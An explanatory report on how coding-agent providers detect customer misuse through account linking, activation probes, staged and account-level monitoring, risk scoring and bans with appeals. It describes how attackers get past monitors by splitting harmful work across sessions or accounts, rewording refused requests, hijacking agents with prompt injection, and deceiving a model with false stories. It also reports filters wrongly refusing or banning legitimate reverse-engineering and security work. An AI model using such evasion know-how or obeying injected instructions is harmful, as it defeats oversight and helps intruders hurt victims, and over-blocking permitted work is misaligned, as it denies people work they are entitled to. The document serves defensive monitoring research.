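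VPNs make IP addresses less reliable for linking accounts. Two strangers who use the same VPN server appear to share an address, and one operator who switches between servers appears to be in several countries. A provider can give less weight to addresses that belong to known VPN companies, but then it loses one of its ways to link accounts.

Build servers, which automatically test and package software, are a particular problem for coding agents. Many companies rent them from the same few suppliers and run agents on them, so agents working for unrelated companies can share network addresses and run on nearly identical machines. If those companies also schedule their jobs for midnight, the agents will start work together every night. A system like SynchroTrap could easily flag them wrongly as a coordinated attack.

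Coding agents also make customers look more alike. People vary in how fast they type, what mistakes they make and when they take breaks, but agents built on the same product start with the same built-in instructions and tend to run similar commands. Customers also copy prompt templates from tutorials and install the same plugins, so a new plugin might put identical text into thousands of unrelated accounts within a day. The provider has to remove text that comes with popular tools before it compares prompts, and recalculate how rare each template is as habits change.

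Operators with few accounts are also hard to find. Facebook could ignore clusters below 200 accounts because it was mainly looking for spam and fake popularity, which require many accounts. Someone breaking into networks may need only a few. The Iranian developer described earlier had free accounts in 16 one-person organizations, and the North Korean malware group opened four accounts. To catch groups this small, a provider needs strong links, such as a shared card or device, or a link to an account it has already banned.

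Stolen API keys present another problem because the accounts belong to different customers. Comparing the owners or payment cards of the accounts the French-speaking hacktivist used would not have linked them. The provider could compare sessions instead. If keys belonging to several unrelated companies are suddenly used from the same unfamiliar machine, one thief is probably using them all, and the provider should replace the keys rather than close the accounts.

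## Detecting misuse in the agent's work

Linking accounts can show that one person runs forty of them, but not whether that person is breaking into hospital networks or testing a shopping app. To find that out, the provider needs to look at patterns in the agent's work.

### What passes through the model

A cloud host can measure how much processing and network traffic a rented server uses and see which addresses the server contacts. The host doesn't normally open the customer's files, and encryption hides most of what the server sends. A coding agent service, by contrast, receives the work in readable form.

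In the hospital example, a host would see a burst of connections from the customer's server to the hospital's. The agent's provider would see the customer's instructions, the command that started the scan, the list of weak points it found, and whatever the customer asked for next. If the agent opened a file of patient records, the provider would receive those too.

But the provider sees only what passes through the model. If a customer copies a finished program out of the session and runs it by hand, the provider has the code but doesn't know what the program did.

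### Signals and their innocent explanations

Honest work can produce every signal that a provider might look for.

| Signal | What it may indicate | Innocent work that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with systems the customer does not appear to own | An intruder looking for a way in | Hired penetration tests, bug bounties, ordinary work for a client |
| Handling other people's passwords or login tokens | An intruder collecting stolen logins | Moving users to a new login system, responding to a leak |
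| The same task against many organizations | An attacker working through a list of victims | IT support for many clients, internet-wide research surveys |
| Parallel sessions around the clock | An automated attack | Overnight tests, large code migrations, teams in several time zones |
| A sudden change in purpose | A stolen API key | A new job, a new client, a security review before a launch |
| Rewording a refused request again and again | A search for wording that works | A filter's mistake that the customer is trying to get past |

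*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the last signal, repeated attempts to get around refusals, among the misuse to monitor.

Round-the-clock work is probably the weakest sign of misuse, because running overnight is one of the main reasons to buy an agent. Scanning someone else's system is stronger evidence but has many lawful explanations.

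The provider can learn more by considering the signals together. An IT firm may use passwords from thirty clients, but those passwords will often appear in the firm's own instructions or settings because the clients supplied them. An intruder's agent is more likely to find a password partway through a session, in a file on somebody else's machine, and then try it elsewhere. A hired tester's agent does this too, but normally for one client at a time.

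A sudden change in how an account is used is most useful for catching stolen credentials, which Anthropic finds hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behavior. If an account has been used for a year to work on invoicing software and its agent starts scanning political parties' mail servers, the provider has good reason to call the customer, as a bank would. This check doesn't work for new accounts, which have no history to compare with.

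### Monitoring in stages

Having a strong model check every step of every session could cost a large fraction of what it costs to run the agent. Providers can instead run a cheap check on everything and use more expensive checks only on what it flags. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both do this.

The first stage is often a probe, a small classifier that works on the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) explains that a probe adds only its own small calculation, because the model has to compute the activations anyway.

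When the probe's score passes a threshold, a stronger model checks the flagged passage and the conversation around it. The check may show that the apparent attack is a test of the customer's own login page. The provider can hold the agent's next command until the check finishes, which may protect a victim but makes an honest customer wait. Or the provider can let the agent continue and just record the result.

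The third stage covers the whole account. A model briefly summarizes the flagged sessions and ideally some unflagged ones. A useful summary would list the organizations the agent contacted, where any passwords came from, what authorization the customer claimed and what the agent refused to do.

Finally, a human analyst reads the summary and the original passages it is based on, because both the summary and the agent can be wrong. Claude, for example, gave the Chinese espionage group passwords that did not work. The analyst can also look at the account's payments and devices, or ask the customer for a contract.

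Suppose a service handles a million sessions a day. If the probe flags 1 percent, the stronger model reviews 10,000 sessions. If that model flags 5 percent of those, 500 sessions go into account summaries, and analysts might open 50 accounts. Each stage reduces the work for the next, but it can also discard real attacks. If the probe catches 90 percent of malicious sessions and the stronger model flags 90 percent of those, only 81 percent reach the account summary. The later stages can't recover the rest, so it makes sense to also send them a small random sample of unflagged sessions.

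Flagged sessions can also lead to changes to the model. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes work with the company's fine-tuning teams on problems found through monitoring. This work may include changing how training rewards the model or adjusting the standing instructions of a model already in use.

### Judging the account as well as the request

A customer might ask the agent, in separate requests, to list the services running on a machine, check whether a password still works, and sort a table of customer records. Each request could be ordinary work. The purpose becomes clear only when someone compares the requests and notices that the machine, the password and the table belong to a company with no connection to the customer. The espionage group's program sent Claude small tasks of this kind.

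*Magnet* (2026), a study of misuse spread over several sessions, found that monitors that judge each session on its own fail for this reason, across different subjects and model families. It recommends tracking what a user has got the system to produce over time, separately from any guess about intent. If an agent has built a scanner, a password tester and a tool for copying files out of networks for a user within a month, the combination deserves attention even if each request sounded reasonable.

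A provider can combine this evidence in a running account score. Suppose a monitor gives each session a suspicion score from 0 to 1 and flags anything above 0.8. The provider also keeps a score for the account, which fades by 10 percent a day:

today's account score = 0.9 × yesterday's account score + the sum of today's session scores

Suppose the provider reviews any account that scores above 2. An extortionist who runs one session a day, each scoring 0.4, never triggers the session monitor, but the account score passes 2 on the seventh day and eventually levels off at 4. A developer whose single daily session scores 0.05 is not reviewed, because that account's score levels off at 0.5.

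But a simple sum also rises with volume, so the total for a developer who runs ten sessions a day at 0.05 each would level off at 5, above the extortionist's. The provider can avoid this by ignoring low scores or counting only the few highest. The hired tester is harder to tell from the extortionist, because two weeks of authorized testing might also score 0.4 a day. It therefore helps to count separately the things that differ between them, such as how many unrelated organizations the agent has tried to enter.

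*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that accumulates evidence across accounts. An ordinary monitor first scores each request. Software then groups the request with similar ones from any account and adds up the highest scores in the group. If the total passes a threshold, a language model reads the related requests together.

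The researchers split attacks across accounts and hid them in simulated traffic, with 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Their monitor caught 65.8 percent of the attacks while wrongly refusing a request in 1.47 percent of harmless conversations. The best ordinary monitor caught 55 percent at the same false positive rate. At a looser setting, their monitor caught 85 percent and disrupted 4.3 percent of harmless conversations, while the ordinary monitor disrupted 9 percent to catch as many. Their monitor added almost no delay to about 99 percent of requests.

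The improvement is useful but modest. An attack counted as caught if the monitor blocked any of its requests, so some had already made progress before they were blocked. The advantage also narrows as harmless traffic grows very large, and a real service probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

The study also found that the monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. More text within a single conversation helped only up to a few thousand tokens (words or parts of words). In an earlier version of the monitor, ambiguous examples stayed in memory too long and caused many false positives. This is a good reason to let an account score fade over time.

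### The Iris Cyber Probe

The most detailed public study of a probe for cyber misuse is *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., November 2026), from the AI company Reflection AI. It describes the Iris Cyber Probe, which monitors the company's Beam model.

For each token Beam processes, Iris takes the 5,120 numbers entering one of Beam's layers and reduces them to 64. It combines these with a small memory of the conversation so far to produce a harm score between 0 and 1. The memory starts empty in each conversation, so the score can reflect earlier messages but not the customer's previous conversations. Iris has about 350,000 adjustable parameters, compared with roughly 501 billion in Beam.

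The training data came from 52,387 conversations containing about 2.1 billion tokens. Slightly over half of the conversations came from deployment. A third came from an automated attacker that the team built to push agents into harmful work, often in simulated computer systems. Two suppliers, Gray Swan and Handshake, provided the rest.

The researchers used a language model to divide each conversation into chunks, each covering one request, action or explanation. A language model then answered policy questions about each chunk. Defensive work, such as writing a patch, always counted as harmless, and credential theft always counted as harmful. Dual-use work, such as scanning a network, counted as harmful only if it had a malicious purpose. The researchers kept a label only when every plausible answer to the questions led to it. This left just over a million labeled chunks for training, 22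 percent of them harmful.

They then chose a threshold at which Iris flagged at most 5 percent of the benign traces (records of single conversations) in a separate validation set. On 6,282 new traces, Iris caught 93.1 percent of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7 percent for Kimi K3, a general-purpose model that read the text. The table shows the results for Iris and three text monitors at the 5 percent setting and a stricter 1 percent setting.

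| Monitor | Harmful chunks caught at 5% | Harmful chunks caught at 1% | Harmful traces caught at 5% | Harmful traces caught at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 93.1% | 65.0% | 94.1% | 80.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.7% | 27.7% | 92.6% | 64.9% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 60.6% | 36.8% | 90.7% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.0% | 13.9% | 85.8% | 40.1% |

At the 5 percent setting, Iris has a large lead in locating harm within a conversation, but it beats Kimi K3 by only 1.5 percentage points in detecting whether a conversation contains any harm. Locating harm matters for stopping an agent before its next command, but a provider deciding which customers to investigate may care more about whole conversations. At the 1 percent setting, Iris has a clear lead on both measures.

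The comparison also favors Iris in two ways. Iris learned from the same labeling process that supplied the test's correct answers, while the text monitors were general-purpose models working from a written policy. Iris also flagged more chunks labeled harmless than Kimi K3 did, 10.8 percent against 7.2 percent. Most of these were in conversations that contained harm elsewhere, and many of those the researchers inspected did appear harmful. Iris flagged only 0.8 percent of chunks in wholly benign conversations.

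Iris often flags misuse early enough to be useful. Of the 2,828 harmful traces, it first flagged 1,865 during or before the first harmful chunk and 795 later, and it missed 168.

The researchers also replayed attacks that an automated tool from Gray Swan had used successfully against Beam. The share of attempts that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27 percent to 0.56 percent. However, Iris still missed at least one successful attempt for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviors tested. The tool had received no feedback from Iris, so the result doesn't show how well Iris would stop an attacker who adapted to it.

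Iris's effect on performance depends on how the provider arranges its hardware. The researchers served Beam to 64 simultaneous users on four Nvidia B300 chips. Running Iris on a fifth chip reduced Beam's output by only 0.6 percent, but output per chip fell by about a fifth because the provider now needed five chips. When Iris shared one of the original four, output fell by 4.8 percent and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. At that load, sharing seems better unless one extra chip can run Iris for several groups of servers.

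### Catching harm at the right time

A monitor can recognize a harmful session but flag it at the wrong time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor configurations for this in October, using about 6,200 synthetic traces. A monitor got credit only if its first flag fell within a harm window, which runs from when the agent first commits to something harmful until it carries out the overall goal.

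At message 25 of one trace, the agent commits to sending a phishing email. It then collects the passwords that come back and, at message 68, mails stolen data to the attacker. Flagging the trace as early as message 1 would be unfair to the customer, but waiting until message 71 would be too late to help the victim.

The benchmark includes attacks in which the customer splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. The researchers allowed each monitor to flag up to 10 percent of harmless traces. A monitor given only the agent's current message caught 78 percent of these attacks, and one given the whole conversation caught 96 percent. But the second monitor's first flag fell inside the harm window in only 17 percent of the attacks. For the best configuration, that figure was about 50 percent.

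Most of the badly timed flags came too early, often while the agent was doing preparatory work. Early flags are a serious problem if each one stops the agent, but they matter much less if they only add to the account score, because the provider can wait to see what the customer does next.

In a prompt injection attack, an outsider hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows them as though they came from the customer. Monitors that judged the agent's actions detected these attacks well. One that the researchers proposed scored 0.985 at separating harmful from harmless traces, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The equivalent monitor that judged the content of the tasks scored 0.52. A provider also needs to find out where the instructions came from, or it could ban a customer whose agent was hijacked.

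The benchmark counts a flag as a mistake if the model refuses the harmful request and does nothing wrong. Monitors that judged actions still made this mistake on 28 to 48 percent of such refusals with most of the models tested. This is the wrong standard for customer due diligence, because a customer who asks for help robbing a hospital has revealed something important even if the agent refuses. The provider should record the request as evidence about the customer, and the refusal to show that the agent did no harm that time.

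### Test results and live traffic

Pramod and colleagues caution against treating their detection scores as evidence that monitors are ready to control real traffic. One model completed all the traces and simulated the tool results, and a good score doesn't show that a monitor would work against someone deliberately trying to avoid it. Language models also labeled where harm first appeared in the split-up attacks. When two different models labeled the same 40 traces, they marked exactly the same message in only 67.5 percent of them.

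Real sessions can also differ from the training data. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short texts failed on long ones. This is a serious weakness for monitoring coding agents, whose sessions can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Iris was trained on long sessions, but its results still varied by source. At the 1 percent setting, it caught 92.1 percent of harmful synthetic traces but only 72.7 percent of harmful traces from deployment data.

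The false positive rate also varied across datasets. Alfano and colleagues ran Iris on 3,217 benign coding sessions from SWE-chat, a separate collection. At the 5 percent setting, it flagged only 0.56 percent of them, probably because the validation set contained unusually difficult benign examples. The low rate is encouraging for ordinary programmers, though it could still mean thousands of false flags a day on a large service. Iris flagged about 19 percent of benign traces from Gray Swan, although that estimate is imprecise. False flags may therefore fall mostly on people doing legitimate security work.

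The labels create another uncertainty because Alfano and colleagues excluded chunks on which the language model's answers pointed to different conclusions. This probably made the training data cleaner, but it removed from the test some of the difficult dual-use cases that a live monitor would have to classify. Iris also works only with Beam's activations, so a provider would have to train and test a new probe for a different model.

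*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents some of Anthropic's results from live use. Anthropic's researchers ask Claude for a short safety assessment after each response. Claude identifies any potentially harmful request and the type of harm, states whether it refused, gives a one-sentence explanation, and assigns a priority score for human review. The check takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and needs to produce only a few more tokens.

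On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1 percent. These figures measure agreement with that classifier, so they don't count misuse that both missed. Since Anthropic introduced self-assessment in June, it has also found large-scale misuse that the company's other methods had not identified, which is better evidence of its practical value than the agreement rate.

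If a customer's false story has persuaded Claude to help, the same model may also accept the story when it assesses the conversation. Because this assessment is only partly independent of the original decision, the method makes more sense as an additional layer of monitoring than as a replacement for a separate model, and Anthropic uses it that way.

### What monitoring cannot see

Under zero data retention, the provider has no stored conversations to summarize by account or show to a human analyst. It could in principle keep a running score of how suspicious each account looks and discard the text, if the contract allowed it. An analyst would then know that an account looked suspicious but not why.

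Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta in November 2026, keeps conversations in storage the customer controls. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that it helps zero-retention customers find misuse spread across many requests. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) also describes it as a way to detect misuse with zero data retention.

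The arrangement seems best suited to cases of stolen credentials, because the customer is a victim and wants the misuse found. If the customer is the attacker, its value depends on whether they can delete the records or turn off the monitoring.

Anthropic's retention rules may also miss many of the models that attackers use. The 30-day requirement applies to its most capable models, but every case in Anthropic's September 2026 report except one distillation case involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. This pattern may change, since Fable 5 was available for only about two months of the reporting period.

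Access through another company's cloud splits the evidence of misuse between companies. The company running the model has the activations, so it can use a probe, and it may also have the conversations. The model's maker may have neither. If an attacker uses one account at Amazon Bedrock and another directly with Anthropic, each company may see only part of the work and judge it harmless. Anthropic plans to support Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry and Google's Agent Platform, which could extend monitoring to those services but would not by itself connect one customer's accounts across them.

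Even a provider that can see all of the agent's work lacks proof that the customer is authorized to request it. In one synthetic conversation from the Iris study, a customer tells the agent to overwrite a billing database beyond recovery and calls the job routine offboarding. Iris flagged both the request and the agent's attempt to carry it out, while Kimi K3 flagged neither. The study labels the request harmful, but a real administrator retiring an old database might give almost the same instructions.

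Providers could get some of the missing evidence before the work starts. Many website services already ask customers to prove they control a domain by publishing a code on it. A coding agent service could ask for similar proof before a scan, or ask a testing firm to upload its contract and list the systems it has permission to test. The monitor could then compare the agent's targets with that list.

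This wouldn't cover everything. An agent contacts many outside systems in ordinary work, so the provider would have to limit the requirement to activities such as scanning and attempts to log in. Some clients may not want an AI company to know that they are testing their defenses. And controlling a domain doesn't prove permission to test every system behind it, since an intruder who has taken over a website may be able to publish the code.

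## From signals to a decision

An analyst who opens a flagged account usually finds mixed evidence. Suppose the account is four days old, the customer paid with a prepaid card, and the agent found a password on one company's server and tried it on another's. The customer could be an intruder, or a security tester whose two clients share an IT supplier. The provider has to estimate how likely the customer is to be malicious, then choose a response that fits the estimate.

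### Why rare abuse makes errors common

The estimate depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all customers who are malicious. Nobody appears to have published one for coding agents, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose a service has 2 million accounts and 200 of them, or one in 10,000, belong to malicious customers. A monitor that detects 90 percent of malicious accounts will flag 180 of them and miss 20. The table shows the results at three false positive rates.

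| False positive rate | Malicious accounts flagged | Legitimate accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 180 | About 20,000 | 0.9 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 180 | About 2,000 | 8 percent |
| 0.01 percent | 180 | About 200 | 47 percent |

If the monitor flags 1 percent of legitimate accounts, about 99 percent of the accounts it flags are legitimate. Catching more malicious accounts would barely improve its precision. Even if it caught all 200, its precision would be only 1 percent at the same false positive rate.

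Even the 0.01 percent rate is hard to achieve for whole accounts. Published tests of monitors mostly measure false positives per conversation, at rates of 1 percent or more, and an account can have hundreds of conversations. If a monitor wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000, a developer who has 200 conversations in a month has about a 2 percent chance of at least one false flag. A provider that suspended accounts after a single flag would soon lose many of its best customers.

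### Combining several signals

The provider can do better by combining signals. Bayes' rule gives the method, and it is simplest with odds. If one account in 10,000 is malicious, the odds before any evidence are 1 to 9,999. Each signal then has a likelihood ratio, which is the share of malicious accounts that show the signal divided by the share of legitimate accounts that show it. If the signals are independent, the provider multiplies:

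new odds = starting odds × ratio for signal 1 × ratio for signal 2 × ratio for signal 3

Here are some made-up figures for the four-day-old account.

| Signal | Malicious accounts with it | Legitimate accounts with it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account less than a week old | 40 percent | 10 percent | 4 |
| Prepaid card | 50 percent | 10 percent | 5 |
| Agent tries one organization's password on another's system | 60 percent | 0.3 percent | 200 |

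The three ratios multiply to 4,000, so the odds become 4,000 to 9,999, or a probability of 29 percent. Almost all of the increase comes from the password. With only the new account and the prepaid card, the probability is 0.2 percent, and a provider that closed every such account would be wrong 998 times in 1,000.

Multiplying the likelihood ratios gives the wrong answer if the signals are correlated, as it did when linking accounts by shared devices and browsers. New customers may be much more likely than established ones to use prepaid cards, perhaps because many are students trying the service for a month. Suppose 40 percent of legitimate new accounts use a prepaid card, compared with 50 percent of malicious new accounts. Once the provider knows the account is new, the card has a likelihood ratio of only 1.25. The correct product is 4 × 1.25 × 200, or 1,000, and the probability that the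 account is malicious falls from 29 percent to 9 percent.

The provider therefore needs to measure each signal among accounts that already show the others, or use past cases to fit a statistical model that does this automatically. Neither method works well with few confirmed cases. If a provider has identified only 50 intruders, perhaps two or three of them will show a given combination of signals, which is too few to estimate a ratio reliably.

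The starting odds are just as uncertain. If only one account in 100,000 is malicious, the same three independent signals give a probability of about 4 percent. A provider can roughly estimate the starting odds by having analysts review a random sample of accounts, but if one in 10,000 is malicious, a sample of 5,000 will probably contain none. A score of 29 percent is therefore too imprecise to decide a ban and is best used to rank accounts for review.

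### What happens to bank alerts

Banks have decades of experience turning signals into decisions. Their transaction monitoring software raises an alert when a payment looks unusual, and an investigator decides whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with FinCEN. Police and other agencies can search the reports and may ask the bank for more information.

*Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, found that the 19 participating banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed just over 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs), or roughly one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4 percent of SARs. These figures suggest that about one alert in 600 led to a follow-up, although some SARs start with a tip from bank staff rather than an alert.

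Sanctions screening had an even lower yield. When the banks compared payments and accounts with US sanctions lists, the median rate of true matches was 0.00004 percent, and some banks found no true customer matches.

Newer figures show that reporting has increased, but they don't measure whether the reports have become more useful. US financial institutions filed more than 4.1 million SARs in 2025, a record and about 8 percent more than in 2024, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026). Banks, savings associations and credit unions filed about 2.2 million of them. The consultancy EY (2018) surveyed European and other banks and found that the share of alerts that became SARs had not improved since 2014.

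A later Bank Policy Institute survey found that banks spend an average of 21.41 hours on each SAR, compared with FinCEN's estimate of 1.98 hours, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*. If the banks' figure applied to all 2.2 million SARs from 2025, those reports would have taken about 47 million hours, the annual work of more than 20,000 people. The institute lobbies for lighter rules, so it has reason to emphasize the burden.

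Reports can also be useful even if few of them lead to follow-up. ABA Banking Journal's *Bank Secrecy Act filings used in most IRS-CI financial crime investigations* (2026) reports that the US tax agency's criminal investigators have used bank filings in nearly all their financial crime investigations. This is consistent with a low follow-up rate, because investigators may read a report without contacting the bank, and a few useful reports per case would still leave millions that nobody needed.

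The congressional watchdog GAO found in *Bank Secrecy Act* that banks have trouble telling which suspicious activity reports (SARs) are useful, because agencies don't regularly give them feedback. Regulators could instead reduce the number of reports by raising the reporting threshold. Banks generally have to report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more. Doubling that threshold would have cut SARs by 21 percent in 2018, according to FinCEN analysis cited by GAO, but that figure doesn't show how many useful reports would have been lost.

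Bank examiners can make the problem worse by rewarding activity. *Testimony of Greg Baer*, which presented the industry's case to the Senate, criticized examiners for focusing on what they can count, such as alerts and SARs. Industry testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives (May 2026) described a bank that law enforcement had praised for high-impact work while examiners criticized its paperwork. A coding agent provider could easily make the same mistake by judging its safety team on how many accounts the team bans.

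Banks can tolerate so many false alarms partly because a SAR is confidential and the customer usually keeps the account. A wrong SAR wastes an investigator's time and exposes some private information, but the florist can still pay her suppliers. A coding agent provider that banned customers on equally weak evidence would do far more damage.

### Closing accounts by group

Some banks avoid the work of judging individual customers by refusing whole categories of them, a practice regulators call de-risking. If bank staff cost $50 an hour, a suspicious activity report that takes 21.41 hours costs about $1,070, which may be more than the bank earns from a small business in a year.

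In 2013, Barclays told many British money-transfer companies that it would close their accounts. One of them, Dahabshiil, handled a large share of the money that Somalis abroad sent home, and it won a temporary injunction. In 2018, GAO estimated from a survey that 80 percent of banks along the US border with Mexico had limited or refused accounts for customers considered at high risk of money laundering, because those customers drew extra scrutiny from examiners.

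The Bank Policy Institute's own figures suggest how many honest customers such a policy affects. The surveyed banks rated about 2.36 million customers "high risk". In 2017, they filed SARs on a median of roughly 6 percent of these customers, and law enforcement followed up on 0.3 percent. The banks will have missed some criminals, but the great majority of high-risk customers gave them nothing to report that year.

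Banning a whole country is even harder to justify for coding agents. Suppose one in 1,000 customers from a country is malicious, ten times the rate elsewhere. A ban would remove 999 honest customers for each malicious one. Country can still count as one signal among several, with a likelihood ratio of about 10, but it isn't enough for a ban by itself.

Anthropic hasn't explained whether it did anything like this to the people who lost access after showing Russian passports. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China either, but Meduza found that some users with Chinese passports had passed the same verification, so nationality wasn't decisive, at least for them.

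### Matching the response to the evidence

A 29 percent probability is too low for a ban, because about seven in ten such customers would be honest, but it is too high to ignore. Often the best next step is to ask the customer. Suppose the provider requests the contract for the test, and 80 percent of malicious customers fail to produce a convincing one within a day, compared with 20 percent of honest customers. A failure has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the probability from 29 to 62 percent. If instead the client confirms the contract by telephone, and honest customers are 50 times as likely as malicious ones to get that confirmation, the probability falls from 29 percent to below 1 percent.

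Even when intrusions are very costly, a ban is worth its extra cost over a temporary pause only if it prevents harm that the pause would not. Suppose an intrusion costs its victim $500,000, a wrongful ban costs the customer $5,000, and a four-hour pause costs an honest customer $50. If the only alternative to a ban were doing nothing, expected costs would favor banning anyone with more than about a 1 percent chance of being malicious. But a pause gives an analyst time to read the session, so it could prevent most of the same damage at a hundredth of the cost.

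The table suggests what evidence five responses should require.

| Response | What the provider does | Evidence it should require |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Lowers usage limits or briefly delays risky commands | One or two weak signals, such as a new account with a prepaid card |
| Ask | Requests a contract or an explanation, or calls the company | Several independent signals, or a sudden change in the account's work |
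| Restrict | Blocks scanning and exploit work, or switches to a weaker model | Repeated dual-use work without evidence of permission |
| Suspend | Stops the whole account during a review | Strong evidence that harm is happening now, such as an agent copying files from an outsider's network |
| Ban | Closes the account permanently | A person has confirmed the misuse and considered any innocent explanation |

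The provider shouldn't always start with the mildest response. The ShinyHunters affiliates took over one victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so an email giving the customer a day to reply would not have stopped them. When harm is in progress, the provider should suspend the account before asking the customer to explain. It can automate steps that are easy to undo but require a person to approve a ban.

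Providers already use several of these responses. Anthropic warns customers when it believes their prompts break its usage policy. For API customers, it bases the warnings on how much violating activity it sees across the whole account, according to its *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*. OpenAI can warn, limit or terminate an account, and its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists the severity of the violation and any earlier violations among the factors it considers. Google's standard response to misuse of Gemini or its coding app, Antigravity, is to warn the user and disable only that service, according to a company statement reported in *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026).

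Claude Code's switch to the older Opus 4.8, which van de Meer ran into, is a much milder restriction than a suspension. KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus* (2026) explains that the session stays on the older model until the user switches back. An honest customer gets worse help for a while but keeps the account and the work. A determined attacker can switch back and try again, but those repeated attempts would give the provider more evidence.

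### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic publishes half-yearly counts of the accounts it bans, the appeals it receives and the bans it reverses. The latest figures are in *System Trust and Reporting* (Anthropic, 2026). Earlier editions give the figures for late 2024 (Anthropic, February 2025), early 2025 (Anthropic, August 2025) and late 2025 (Anthropic, archived copy).

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals as a share of appeals |
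|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4 percent |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | About 1,000 | 3 percent |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3 percent |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11 percent |

Between the last two periods, bans rose almost eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. The figures don't show whether Anthropic made more mistakes as it banned more people or whether it reviewed appeals more generously.

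The totals also give little information about hackers, because they cover all of Anthropic's products and every kind of violation, including use from countries where Claude isn't available. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse over a year, a tiny fraction of the totals.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, or 0.4 percent of the total, but its real error rate is probably higher because more than 96 percent of banned accounts never appealed. Many of these presumably belonged to spammers, but some honest customers will have given up, missed the notice or opened another account. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. That figure is surely too high, because honest customers have more reason to appeal, but it is so far above 42,000 that the number of reversals is a poor guide to the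 number of wrongful bans.

Reversals also depend on the quality of the review, since the company that imposed the ban decides the appeal. A reviewer who sees the same misleading summary that led to the ban may well reach the same conclusion. Some reversals are themselves mistakes, because a malicious customer can tell a convincing story on appeal.

Social networks reverse many more of their decisions. The largest online platforms in the EU fully or partly reversed the original decision in 39.1 percent of the complaints they ruled on in the second half of 2025, according to the blogger Maynard in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. But the complaints covered moderation decisions in general, and a few companies dominated the total, so the figure isn't a fair benchmark for account bans.

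OpenAI doesn't appear to publish a worldwide count of bans and appeals. Its *Trust & transparency* has counts of government data requests and child safety reports. Its EU figures wouldn't substitute for a worldwide count, because the *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says OpenAI classifies warnings as suspensions, and the letter's list of covered services doesn't include Codex.

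An audit would give a better measure. The provider could pick a few hundred bans at random, including ones nobody appealed, and give the original evidence to reviewers who don't know the first decision. Mixing in some accounts it hadn't banned could also show how often the reviewers mistake ordinary work for crime.

### Wrongful suspensions

The clearest case is from June 5, 2026, when a technical issue at OpenAI "caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended", according to the company's status page. The timeline in Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026) lists Codex on the web, on the command line and in code editors among the affected products. OpenAI reported that it had restored access nearly five hours after it identified the problem, but it still had to sort out subscriptions and credits. It didn't say how many people had lost access.

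One customer claimed in *Banned for no reason, terrible support* (Madbaron, 2026) that people who appealed early received automatic rejections and stayed banned, while OpenAI restored the accounts of everyone who waited. OpenAI staff replied that the customer's ban came a day before the mass suspension and that specialists had reviewed it by hand, so the customer may be wrong about the cause. But OpenAI's support team also confirmed that it can't reopen an appeal after a final decision, even if the company later fixes a wider problem. A provider that discovers a fault in its detection should recheck every ban the fault could have affected, including those it has already upheld.

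Reverse engineering, or working out how a finished product operates, led to another set of bans. In fall 2026, many people were using coding agents to repair abandoned gadgets or remove advertising from smart TVs. Koebler (2026) reported in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* that some Codex users then received warnings or lost their accounts for "cyber abuse". One of them, who had been working on Samsung TVs, said the ban cost about $500 and denied ever looking for vulnerabilities, according to VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026). Another developer got a warning after a security review of their own code.

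OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni called the blocks "mostly accidental" and blamed "difficult decision boundaries". He said OpenAI does not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex and was fixing the problem. As of November 10, the company hadn't said how many accounts it had banned by mistake or whether it would restore them all. Claude Code users working on similar projects complained about refusals, but VPNLab.io found reports of bans only at OpenAI. The two companies' filters may have made similar mistakes, but refusing a request did less harm than banning an account.

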